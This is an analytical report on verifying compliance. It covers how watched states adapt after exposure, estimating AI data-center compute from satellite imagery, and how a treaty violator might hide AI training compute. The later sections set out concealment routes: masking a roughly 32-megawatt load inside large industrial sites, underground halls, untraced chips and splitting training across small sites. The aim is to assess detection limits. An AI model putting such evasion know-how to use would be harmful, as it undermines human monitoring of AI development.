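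## How fast watched states learn

The countermeasure lag is the time between a watched state learning what gives it away and changing its behavior. A monitor that knows the typical lag can estimate how long a sign will stay useful after the state learns of it. Few cases have reliable dates for both events, but one of the better ones is an Iranian defense site that is now a park.

### The demolition at Lavizan

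In May 2003 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, said that Lavizan-Shian, in northeastern Tehran, housed a biological weapons center. Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center* (2004) describes commercial satellite images that show large buildings on the site on 11 August 2003 and, by 22 March 2004, the buildings gone and the earth scraped bare. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) adds that crews removed topsoil and laid asphalt, which makes it hard to sample the ground for traces of uranium.

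According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), suspicion of nuclear work grew out of the defense ministry's purchase of two whole-body counters, which measure radioactive material inside a person. The IAEA asked for access in June 2004, after the demolition, and took samples at the end of that month.

Iran told the IAEA that it had cleared the land to return it to the city after a dispute between the municipality and the defense ministry, and supplied documents. It said the site had housed a physics center that prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents. It listed eleven activities there but refused to list the equipment. The samples contained no nuclear material, but the inspectors warned that the demolition made such traces very difficult to find and that without the buildings they could not verify what had happened there.

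The bulldozing destroyed evidence, but it attracted attention and didn't end the questions. In *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on IAEA Disclosures Involving Iran (Excerpts)*, the US State Department accused Iran of "bulldozing entire sites" to thwart the IAEA. According to The Times of Israel's *Think tank*, the Institute for Science and International Security reads a later IAEA report as linking Lavizan and three other sites to nuclear material that is still missing.

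The two photographs put limits on the lag:

last unchanged picture − exposure ≤ lag ≤ first changed picture − exposure

For Lavizan, that means about three to ten months. Iran Watch dates the demolition to after November 2003, which would raise the minimum to about six months.

### Seven lags

Iran cleared two other sites after inspectors took an interest in them. At Parchin, a military complex, one building had sat unchanged since early 2004. Trucks and earth-moving equipment arrived a month after the IAEA asked to see it in 2012, according to the Iran Times. Iran called this routine construction, but an IAEA report quoted by The World (2016) noted "virtually no activity" there for years beforehand. At Marivan, where Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons, satellite images show that the outdoor test area stayed largely intact until shortly after inspectors visited in late summer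 2020 (Albright and Burkhard, 2022, *More Demolition at the Marivan Former Nuclear Weapons Development Site*).

| What came to light | How the watched state learned of it | When | First sign of a change | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile sites in Cuba | Public accusation | 22 October 1962 | Canvas over equipment on 25 October | 3 days |
| The KH-11's camera | A spy sold the manual | February and March 1978 | American officials described new hiding in November | 9 months |
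| Iraqi equipment at Abu Ghraib | Inspectors at the gate | 23 June 1991 | Camp empty on 26 June | 3 days |
| Signs of a coming nuclear test at Pokhran | Diplomatic protest and a newspaper report | December 1995 | Disguised preparations in May 1998 | 29 months |
| Lavizan | An opposition group's announcement | May 2003 | Site bare on 22 March 2004 | 10 months |
| A building at Parchin | Request for access | Early 2012 | Earth-moving equipment a month later | 1 month |
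| The Marivan test area | Inspectors' visit | Late summer 2020 | Digging at a bunker that fall | A few months |

The figures in the last column are maximums, and some are probably far too high. Before the 1998 tests, India's engineers had only one occasion to use what they learned in 1995. In May 1996, American analysts missed a nuclear device going into a shaft, so India's lag may have been five months or less.

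Even a maximum lag is correct only if the date of exposure is correct. If the Soviet Union learned about the KH-11 before Kampiles sold the manual, its true lag could have been longer than nine months.

Some changes may also have had other causes. Hansen thinks the Soviet crews in Cuba covered their missiles partly to hide how many there were and to protect them from sabotage. Any one of the Iranian demolitions could be a coincidence, though three in a row are harder to explain that way. Analysts also photograph a site more often once somebody has named it, so they are more likely to notice changes there.

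The table leaves out the cases that would matter most. It omits states that learned quickly and hid well, because outsiders don't know they hid anything, and this makes states look worse at hiding than they are. It also omits states that learned and did nothing, since they have no second date, so states look quicker to respond than they are. An average would mean very little with only seven cases, three of them Iranian.

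### Habits, buildings and physics

A plausible rule is that states change their habits in days or months and their buildings in years, but can hardly change physical requirements such as heat, mass and power at all.

The rule works fairly well for habits. Crews can throw canvas over a missile or drive a truck out of a camp within hours. Hiding from the KH-11 could take longer because bases first had to receive its schedule. But states don't always respond to a sensor they know about. Soviet planners knew that U-2s flew over Cuba and still left their launch sites in the open. In 2026 American crews seem to have repeatedly parked a radar plane on the same exposed taxiway in Saudi Arabia, although pictures of the base were on sale.

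For buildings, the rule is wrong as it stands. Lavizan disappeared within ten months. Iran told the IAEA that the physics center there had stopped work in 1998, and a state can demolish a site quickly if it no longer needs it. The people can move, too. An applied physics institute had offices at Lavizan in 2002, and an institute with almost the same name later occupied a building at another site, Mojdeh. Israel bombed that building in June 2025, and Iran International reports that crews had cleared it away by mid-August. (Owners normally clear rubble, so this is weak evidence of concealment.)

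New construction can be fast as well. In October 2024 Israel destroyed the Taleghan 2 building at Parchin. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) report in *Recent Satellite Imagery shows the Construction of a Concrete Sarcophagus* that work on a replacement was under way by mid-May 2025. Their *Imagery Update* of 22 January 2026 describes the new facility as unrecognizable under a concrete shell. Iran had replaced and covered the building within fifteen months of the strike, but its tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain were still under construction after more than five years. Construction time seems to depend more on size and depth than on whether something counts as a building.

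Physical requirements are the most durable signs. Hansen writes that Soviet commanders in Cuba knew canvas could cover their large equipment but not reduce its size. But a new technology can remove a requirement. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recounts that as the missiles improved, the submarines moved to protected waters near home. That also took them farther from Western forces, which were getting better at hunting them.

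Even a feature that a secret site can't do without may not help a monitor identify it. Tarmiya's power line ran underground, and Biopreparat's fermentation halls could have belonged to a vaccine maker. A sign is useful only if it is hard to remove, visible to some sensor and rare at innocent sites.

What a state must give up to make a change, in money, time and lost work, therefore predicts the lag better than the type of sign does. A state gives up far more by moving a working enrichment plant than by taking down an abandoned laboratory, even though both are buildings.

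### The disclosure dilemma

The IAEA was already asking to visit Parchin in October 2004, but Iran left the building there alone until the agency asked for access to it in 2012. When inspectors ask for one building, the owner of a large complex learns exactly where to send the bulldozers, whereas it can learn little about which part to clean from general suspicion of the site.

Carnegie and Carson call this problem the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. If a government publishes evidence that another state is cheating, other governments may join in pressing that state to stop. But the evidence also shows the state how it was caught, and it can then adapt. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials kept quiet, although they recognized that publicity would help stop the program.

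The United States published its evidence on Cuba, and its intelligence agencies later assessed the harm this had done. In a March 1963 memo, the CIA warned that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Carnegie and Carson see two problems with the obvious compromise of announcing a conclusion without the evidence. Other governments cannot check the claim or build on it, and they know that the accuser has a stake in the outcome.

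The lag determines how much a disclosure costs. Suppose a sign is worth V a month to the monitor and would stay secret for another M months. If the monitor reveals it, the sign keeps working for the length of the lag, L. The cost is then

V × (M − L)

or zero if L is longer than M. Take a secret that would otherwise last five years. If the target can change its habits in three months, disclosure costs the monitor 57 months of evidence. If the target needs four years to rebuild a plant, it costs twelve. Carnegie and Carson identify two situations in which disclosure costs little, and both fit the formula. The target may be unable to adapt, perhaps because it cannot afford to move a program underground, which makes L long. Or it may be about to find out anyway through a leak, which makes M short.

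*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) proposes that states give their intelligence to an international organization that can keep it secret, check it and publish only its conclusions. The paper reports that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's program, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to better secrecy. The study also covers only known programs.

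An organization can keep the source of its intelligence secret more easily than the location it concerns. The IAEA can guard a satellite photograph carefully, but its inspectors still reveal the location when they ask to see a particular building. The state that supplies the photograph also chooses which violations the inspectors hear about. Information can also leak. An official at one international organization told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states to break into some of its systems.

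Governments may also stay silent about violations for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it.

A government may reveal a secret military capability to impress a rival, but the rival may then find a way around it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study this choice in peacetime and conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it. Holmes objects that the choice is rarely all or nothing, since a navy can show that it is able to hit distant ships while hiding the technical details of its missiles.

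This partial approach helps monitors deter a government from building a secret plant more than it helps them prove that one exists. A government may hold back if it merely believes that someone would find the plant, but governments deciding whether to impose sanctions will want photographic evidence.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now usually make the more general point that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

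Silo size, for example, was a reasonable guide to missile size until a 1972 agreement limited missile silos. Soviet engineers then had a reason to build larger missiles without proportionally larger silos, as they did with the SS-19.

Goodhart's law affects treaties sooner than espionage. An intelligence agency can use a proxy for years if its target doesn't know about it. A treaty must state what it counts, so the watched state knows the proxy before it signs. In the formula above, M is zero and disclosure does no further harm, but the proxy will last only as long as the lag. Negotiators therefore need proxies that are hard to break, which is one reason proposals for monitoring AI chips focus so much on electric power. Some proxies remain useful despite Goodhart's law. The number of silos remained a good guide to the number of silo-based missiles, because a missile without a silo needs some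 other launcher, and that takes years to develop.

### A model of hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models the contest between hiding and finding nuclear weapons programs as an arms race over visibility. P is states' ability to evade detection, and D is the world's ability to detect them. Neither has a physical unit. P starts at 20 and D at 50 because most experts think detection is currently ahead.

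AI and other commercial technologies raise P along an S-shaped curve:

P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is the time in years and g sets the speed. Allison and Herzog use three speeds, based on technologies that double every 36, 25 or 7 months. In the slowest case, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which it had already passed by late 2026. D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. An alternative "moonshot" program adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

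The gap between P and D determines the chance of detecting a secret program:

chance = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Detection is 98 percent likely if D is 10 points ahead and 12 percent likely if P is 10 points ahead. The moonshot also makes this curve steeper by replacing 0.4 with 0.6. States attempt a secret program once every twenty years on average. In an "opportunistic" version, they try up to four times as often when P is far ahead.

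The model gives these chances of at least one undetected program within ten years:

| Growth of P | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, opportunistic states | Moonshot, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Without opportunism, the expected number of undetected attempts depends almost entirely on when P overtakes D. After that, the expected rate is about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts a year. In the middle case, P overtakes D after 4.4 years, which leaves 5.6 years at that rate, or about 0.25 attempts. The moonshot delays the crossing to 7.2 years. In the fast case, the moonshot delays the crossing only from 1.1 years to 1.4, so it barely reduces the risk. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that quickly, governments would do better to restrict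 the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

That conclusion depends heavily on the chosen numbers. P can rise to 120, while D reaches only 82 even with the moonshot, so evasion eventually wins in every scenario unless governments keep upgrading. In the slow case with the moonshot, P overtakes D about four months after the ten-year period ends, so the near-zero risk in the table is partly a result of ending the period at ten years.

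Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast. They acknowledge that AI also helps analysts search satellite images, but in the model the ability to hide grows smoothly while the ability to detect improves only in occasional jumps. They also assume that the ability to hide grows at the pace of AI and other technologies, although better software doesn't remove the need to dig tunnels. They base their estimate of the rate of attempts partly on secret programs discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that were never found.

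The model also cannot show how fast states learn, because neither side reacts to the other. A detection upgrade in the model works as well in its tenth year as on its first day. If states instead found ways to cancel half of each upgrade's benefit two years after it arrived, the moonshot would cut the chance of an undetected program in the middle case from 23 percent to about 19 percent, rather than to 12 percent.

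## Finding AI data centers from outside

To limit or track AI development, governments need something they can count, and many proposals use chips. Companies train and run large AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. These chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the owner has to remove from the building. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment outside, even though the roof hides the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, six of which would use satellites to look for undeclared sites.

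### From a photograph to a number of chips

The most detailed public method comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of large AI data centers. Its analysts usually start with a company announcement, a news story or a building permit, then look for the site in commercial satellite images. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the analysts had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

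Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers from above. The analysts tell them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. They then identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI has used manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas turn that heat into a number of chips:

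IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. The power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server and network around it.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good site to try this on, because its owner later published the real figures. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it. A satellite image of 8 September 2025 shows 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. The site used Nvidia's GB200 processors. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 50,000 of the same processors at a data center in Texas need 103 megawatts, or 2.06 kilowatts each. That gives

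200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.06 kilowatts ≈ 97,000 chips

Each of these chips has about 2.53 times the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, so the estimate comes to about 245,000 H100-equivalents.

SpaceX later disclosed in a regulatory filing that its first cluster at the site had about 110,000 processors, or 278,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate from the chillers was 12 percent too low. However, Musk had already given the number of chips on social media, so Epoch AI did not make its estimate blind.

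The estimate could have been much further off. A chiller removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it, including how fast the fans turn, and a still photograph doesn't show their speed. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be twice its estimate or half of it. It also calculates that 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2, those margins work out as follows:

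| True capacity compared with the estimate | IT power | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 MW | 49,000 | 123,000 |
| 1.4 times lower | 143 MW | 69,000 | 175,000 |
| As estimated | 200 MW | 97,000 | 245,000 |
| 1.4 times higher | 280 MW | 136,000 | 343,000 |
| Double | 400 MW | 194,000 | 491,000 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it could compare its model with another source, such as a known chip count, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the other figure. But its analysts had adjusted the model to fit some of those comparisons, so it may be less accurate at a new site.

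Even a perfect count of the fans gives only an upper limit on a data center's power, because owners may install far more cooling than their computers need. At Google's data center in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the seven towers at one building, and the water flow listed in a permit implies 212. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building there.

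### The wrong fans and the wrong chips

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat than dry units of the same size. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts caught the mistake because that figure was far too high for a building that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

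Some large sites have hardly any fans to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model and relies on other evidence. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

The type of chip matters about as much as the cooling. Satellite images cannot show the chip type, so unless the owner has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from which chips the company owned at the time. The estimates for five sites, from Epoch AI's main directory and its *Huawei Horinger*, show how much difference the chip type makes.

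| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

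New Carlisle has the most power, but it has less compute than Colossus 2 or Abilene because Amazon's chips do less work per watt. A megawatt at Abilene supports 2.6 times as much compute as one at Horinger. An analyst who assumed a Chinese site had the latest Nvidia chips, when it had Huawei's, could overestimate its compute by that factor even after measuring its power perfectly.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips at a site, their type, or how much power they use. They were right about the type, but power has turned out to be easier to estimate, at least for large sites where the cooling equipment is visible and the owner publishes figures to check estimates against.

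### Whether a site is running

A finished building can stand partly empty for months. By 24 March 2026, the third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete from above, and an analyst who counted finished buildings would have estimated the site's capacity at 412 megawatts. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said 200 megawatts were in operation.

Analysts look for signs that a data center is in use. At Abilene, they found fewer cars parked beside the new buildings than beside the two already running. At Horinger, they saw water vapor above some of the cooling towers and colored smears on some of the fans. The smears appear when fan blades are spinning, because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment.

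Those signs show that some of the equipment is on, but not how much. Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of the racks at Horinger were in use, a rate reported for the wider area. Thermal cameras might help. SatVu launched a replacement for its failed heat-sensing satellite in March 2026, and the new satellite's images should be sharp enough to show which roofs and chillers are warm.

### How much of the world's AI compute Epoch AI has found

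Epoch AI's database listed 13 sites, all in the United States, when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their compute at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide.

The 15 percent is the share Epoch AI had found, not a share that somebody was hiding. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported it that way and noted that the map probably covered only a fraction of the world's data centers.

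The share has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December it was 46 percent, and the directory had grown to 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The latest figure is very uncertain because both the compute at the listed sites and the world total are estimates. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so the missing share could be anywhere from 21 to 70 percent.

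Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not secret. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

Epoch AI learned of most sites in its database because somebody had announced, reported or licensed them, so the database's growth is weaker evidence than it seems that analysts can find secret sites. Even at Horinger, construction began after an official ceremony, and a local government notice helped date one of the buildings. The database shows how well analysts can measure sites they already know about, which is easier than finding one whose owner has kept it secret.

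### Ajman and Colossus

Analysts can also use satellite images to check what owners say about publicly known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for two data centers. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent check of Epoch AI's methods, but this doesn't undermine its comparisons with company statements.

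The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free European satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth.

Images contradict Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern end. Foundation work was still going on in images from late May and June, and the steel frame was nearing completion only in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

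Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It first said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the announcement, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. By April 2025 it was promising an initial phase in December 2026.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. The Federation calls this a clear violation. People in Memphis complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. That July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

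The Colossus study also tested how well an analyst can estimate a site's power from its substations. The local utility had labeled one substation as 150 megawatts, and a newer one was about the same size, so the author inferred another 150. The utility's plans confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

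### Claiming more than is there

Most deception in arms control has involved hiding weapons, but knowingly exaggerating is also deception. A company may exaggerate to impress investors and customers, and a government may do so to make its rivals think it is further ahead in AI than it is.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI published a satellite image that showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The cooling model can be off by a factor of two, but even 700 megawatts would have fallen well short of the claim.

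Neither this case nor Ajman proves that anyone intended to mislead. Builders are often too optimistic, and people use "capacity" for what they have ordered as well as what they have installed. By June, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power, which would put the whole site above a gigawatt once cooling is included. Epoch AI had also been too optimistic, forecasting in November 2025 that the site would pass one gigawatt in February.

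Exaggeration is easier to catch than concealment because the owner has told everyone where to look. An owner could still put up a building with real cooling and power equipment but no chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. An empty decoy would therefore cost nearly a third as much as a real data center, a far higher proportion than for a rubber decoy tank.

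### Clymer's classifier and the 10-megawatt line

Searching a whole country by eye would take an enormous amount of work, so analysts would like software to do it. In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

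Koopmanschap and Barten put the rough limit of what satellites can reliably find at 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis, which is weak evidence even for a rough limit. The program missed all four small sites, but a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss four out of four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). The largest site it missed was also well under 10 megawatts, so the sample can't show whether it would find a site of 5 or 8 megawatts.

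The perfect score on larger sites is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many there were. If a program finds all n sites in a test, its true miss rate could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26 percent for ten sites and 3 percent for a hundred. A test on known data centers is also a poor guide to how the program would do against an owner trying to fool it.

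False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses in a national search. In a country with 100 large data centers and 500,000 other big buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those other buildings would produce 500 false alarms. Even if it found all 100 data centers, five of every six sites it flagged would be false alarms.

Cooling equipment and building size are better reasons than Clymer's test to expect detection to get harder as sites shrink below roughly 10 megawatts. Cooling towers make economic sense only for sites above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into 2,000 square meters, so a row of large towers beside it would stand out. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At a tenth of a megawatt, about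 100 H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

As chips improve, owners can fit more compute below any given power threshold. Epoch AI expects a Google building planned for Omaha in 2028 to provide about 304,000 H100-equivalents from 79 megawatts. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 38,000. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, and a satellite could not pick out a cluster anywhere near that small.

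### Whose chips, and for what

A satellite image does not show who is using the chips. AI developers often rent them from other companies, and the contracts for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha data center but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips.

The image doesn't show what the chips are doing either. The same building can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, with the same chillers on the roof. An agreement that restricted only training would need another way to distinguish it from answering questions.

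In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all the compute at the first Colossus site, one of the world's largest AI data centers, from its competitor SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that compute at 276,000 H100-equivalents. The public learned the terms from documents. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across both Colossus sites, and SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at the second. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* has an image of the first site from 15 June, after the deal, and the only change it notes since February is some solar panels next to the building.

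## Hidden AI compute and the signals that are hard to fake

A company or government breaking an international agreement would try to avoid the announcements, news reports and permits that led Epoch AI to most of the sites in its database. It might put its chips in an ordinary industrial building, in an underground hall, or at many small sites far apart.

### Where international limits stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how much AI compute anyone may use, though the United States and China have begun discussing AI risks. In September, President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for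 AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

The United States and China are a long way from any arrangement for counting chips. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the détente.

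Some people outside government want to go further. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments related to a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

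Numerical limits exist only in researchers' proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found such limits in four: those by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The limits are measured in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform while training a model.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Smallest cluster covered |
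|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 H100s |

(Miotti and Aguirre set the cluster limit as a speed, which this report converts using the H100's rate for 16-bit arithmetic.) The strictest proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts monitoring at 16 chips. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to do the amount of computing the treaty bans. The monitoring threshold is low because an owner could combine many such clusters.

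### A million chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips obey the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are outside it. The first two have crude fallbacks. Inspectors can have a monitored data center switched off, and governments can halt chip production, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The third has no such fallback, because inspectors can't switch off a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first as the limits fall and smaller sites begin to matter.

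Satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, but only if the owner isn't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain. It rests on judgment because nobody has published a test in which a determined owner tried to hide a site that large.

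Chip sales provide a separate check. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

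The bound may be far too high, because a million untraced chips probably belong to many different owners. It could also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A company in the traced group could keep some of its chips in an undeclared building. The total number of chips is also an estimate, and a 5 percent error would add or remove another million. Monitors could also repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where analysts took gaps in the records of old chemical weapons as evidence that the weapons still existed.

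### A hidden run of 10²⁷ operations

A violator would need far fewer than a million chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works out what it would take to secretly train a model using 10²⁷ operations, the level at which two of the proposals would ban training.

Parshall gives the owner two years, because a longer run would not be worth starting. Chips and training methods keep improving, so an owner who starts later gets more from each month of work. If the combined improvement rate is g per year, a run of T years that must end on a fixed date achieves results in proportion to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Parshall assumes that a treaty has slowed progress to 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for methods and 3 percent for spending. That makes g about 0.49 and T about 740 days. The number of chips is then

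operations ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × seconds)

= 10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800

Parshall assumes 40 percent utilization, meaning that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed in practice. The calculation uses the H100's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chips never stop for repairs. At 30 percent utilization the owner would need about 26,300 chips, and with 16-bit arithmetic about twice the original number.

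The two-year window also depends on the treaty slowing progress. At today's rate of progress, the window would be only four and a half months. The owner would then need more than five times as many chips to finish in time, but inspectors would have much less time to find them.

With cooling, 19,800 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. (Parshall's figures for one of Nvidia's newer, liquid-cooled designs imply about 17 megawatts.) A stand-alone building that used 32 megawatts would be hard to hide, so Parshall considers an owner who puts the chips inside a larger industrial site. If the site has to use at least five times that much power to mask the extra load, only about fifty in the United States are large enough. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills and similar plants, and inspectors could visit them all.

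An underground hall would hide the chips but not their heat. Removing 32 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take about three-quarters of a cubic meter of water a second. With air that warms by the same amount, it would take about 2,650 cubic meters a second. The warmed water or air has to come out somewhere, and so does the excavated rock.

### Splitting the work

An owner can avoid building one large site by dividing training among many small ones. In ordinary training, all the chips update a single version of the model after each batch of data, so they need very fast connections and usually share a building. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging changes with the others, so slower connections are enough.

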